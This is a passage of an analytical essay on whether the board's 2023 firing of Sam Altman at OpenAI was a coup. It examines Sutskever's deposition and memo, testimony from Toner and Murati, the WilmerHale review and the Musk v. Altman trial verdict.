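The directors also had no one above them whose power they could have usurped. Fortune (2023) pointed out that investors, who can normally vote out a board they think is failing, had no such right at OpenAI. The 2016 bylaws made the chief executive "subject to control of the Board". It is very hard to describe the firing as a seizure of power when the directors already held the power they used.

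### A year of waiting for the votes

The loose sense of "coup" fits much better, and most of the evidence for it comes from Sutskever himself. He said in his 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". When a lawyer for OpenAI asked what board dynamics he had been waiting for, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." This happened when several directors left in quick succession. Removal took five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six, and four of the six directors were neither Altman nor Brockman.

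Sutskever objected to the lawyer's word "planning" much as he had objected to "coup" at the all-hands. He said removal had not been feasible, "so I was not planning". The distinction is real, since a person can want something for a year without taking steps towards it, but it applies only to the time before the departures, because afterwards removal was feasible and he did take steps.

One episode fits poorly with the idea that Sutskever patiently plotted Altman's removal. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, which he thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and "at least at one point" supported her leaving. Within weeks he needed her vote to remove Altman. It is at least as likely that he had no settled plan yet as that he was hiding one from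 Altman.

Toner testified that the decision to fire Altman began when Sutskever brought her his concerns, Ortutay and O'Brien report. After some discussion, the outside directors asked him for supporting evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with the 52-page memo. He testified that he wanted the directors to know what was in it, and that he thought the appropriate action was "termination". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which has not become public.

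Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, and he used a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". According to Reuters, Sutskever had also been discussing Altman's removal "for a long time" with Murati, then a senior executive under Altman.

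Reuters also reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. His deposition supports a weaker claim, that he considered Altman's removal for a year and collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. ABC7 News reported that he gathered evidence for months, which is more consistent with his account.

A senior executive waited for the votes, compiled a secret file on his boss and helped to remove him without warning. Staff were not unreasonable to call this a coup. But the firing was not a coup in the strict sense, because the board's secrecy does not mean it lacked the authority to fire him. Directors who suspect a chief executive of deceiving them also have an ordinary reason not to tell him what they are collecting.

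A better argument for the stricter charge rests on the purpose of a notice rule, which is to let every director hear the case and answer it. A majority that first removes the two people entitled to notice obeys the rule but defeats that purpose. If the directors did this, the complaint that they acted unfairly has some force, but an unfair decision is not necessarily a usurpation.

### Lying, chaos and the mission

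At the all-hands, Sutskever justified the firing solely in terms of the mission, but on the first page of his memo he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another.

Sutskever connected Altman's behaviour to OpenAI's mission at trial in May 2026, when he testified that such behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal". Reuters reported that the goals he meant included safe AGI. His testimony makes the appeal to duty easier to understand than it was in 2023, but the argument is very general. A chief executive who lies to his managers and sets them against one another would also be bad for a car company, and its directors might say they had a duty to remove him. On this account, the mission made the firing more consequential but was not the reason for it.

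Some of the memo was about quarrels several years old. Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In one section, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In another, he accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave him critical feedback. Sutskever said he was trying to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". That is probably the only way to show a pattern, but the case then depends on the small pieces being right.

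The memo did make one accusation directly about safety, that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon thought of the DSB, the deployment safety board that reviewed new models, in connection with GPT-4 Turbo. If Altman misled a senior executive about a safety review, his candour bore on the mission. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked, Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

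Other witnesses described the same kind of behaviour. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Resistance to oversight relates most directly to the board's duty, and the directors had already raised it in their Sunday night memo to staff.

Murati complained about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said that he was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said Musk was "creating chaos", but also that she said Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Khaleej Times is more likely to be right about whom she meant,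 because Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and the phrase fits her other complaints about Altman.

Altman denied the charge. He told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and Luciano-Adams quotes him as saying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Someone can leave several people with incompatible impressions without meaning to, and a director would find it hard to tell whether it was deliberate. Intent may not have mattered much to the board, which had to be able to rely on what he said, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether he was "lying".

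Sutskever has also become less hopeful about what a change of leader can achieve. When asked in the deposition what kind of person would end up in charge of AGI, he said that "with very few exceptions" it would be someone skilled in using power, and that the choice would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He said this in 2025, so it does not show what he thought in 2023. If he had held this view then, "duty to the mission" would have been harder to argue, because Altman's replacement would probably have been the same type of person.

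### How much anyone checked

The witnesses against Altman are less independent of one another than they appear. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, so when she testified to the same behaviour she was largely confirming her own account. Toner had her own dealings with Altman, but she had also read the memo.

Sutskever verified very little of the memo. According to the memo, Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Kwon about the DSB, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

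The memo suggested that the directors talk to other people, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether they had, and he recalled no discussion with them about doing so. This is a serious weakness in a file meant to end a chief executive's career. Sutskever seems to agree, since he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this" and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". But he also said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view, so he was conceding only that the method was poor.

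Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Testimony at the trial also blamed bad legal advice. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Both explanations could be true, since an inexperienced board is less likely to notice when its lawyers are wrong.

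### The WilmerHale review

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed the special committee that oversaw the outside review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. OpenAI released its own summary of the results on 8 March 2024. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted "within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that they had not realised the firing would "destabilize" the company.

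The first finding supports Sutskever against the coup charge, since a board that acts within its discretion has not seized power. The second finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate" his removal, is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's claim that the firing was a duty. "Did not mandate" is weaker than "did not justify", and a board that can remove a chief executive without cause doesn't need conduct that mandates it. But if nothing Altman did required his removal, the board was free to fire him without being obliged to. Sutskever may have used "duty" more loosely, to mean that the directors were doing their job, and the review does not contradict that.

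The firing was a "consequence of a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This agrees with what Lightcap and Shear said in the first days. The headline's "Clears Him" goes further than the finding. The review concluded that the board had not been obliged to fire Altman, which is not the same as finding that he had been candid.

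It is hard to judge how much weight all this deserves, because the public has only OpenAI's summary. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker article on Altman. The article reported that no written report of the review was ever released, and that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the review. *OpenAI #16*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes a passage in which a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Mowshowitz dismisses the review as "mostly fake".

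That is a critic's verdict, and the public evidence doesn't establish it. Sutskever, who had as much reason as anyone to attack the review, said in his deposition that WilmerHale had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Still, Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that Altman had to go would have undone that deal. OpenAI treats the matter as closed. The special committee said it was "pleased to conclude this review" and had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

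### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

The trial did not settle the question either. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

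Even a ruling on the merits would probably not have addressed the firing itself. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins by becoming a business, and the firing came up largely as evidence about Altman's honesty and who really controlled the nonprofit.

Musk's side used the word "coup" for Altman's return rather than his firing. Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI* reproduces, alleges that Altman and Microsoft forced most of the board to resign and replaced them with compliant allies. Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return. Altman answered that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors, so his return also followed the rules. Anyone who calls the return a coup because of the pressure on the directors is using the word loosely, as OpenAI's staff arguably were when they questioned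 Sutskever.

Press accounts of the trial do not mention any lawyer asking a witness about that exchange, and the published parts of Sutskever's deposition do not cover it. As far as is publicly known, nobody has asked him under oath whether he still disagrees with the word "coup."
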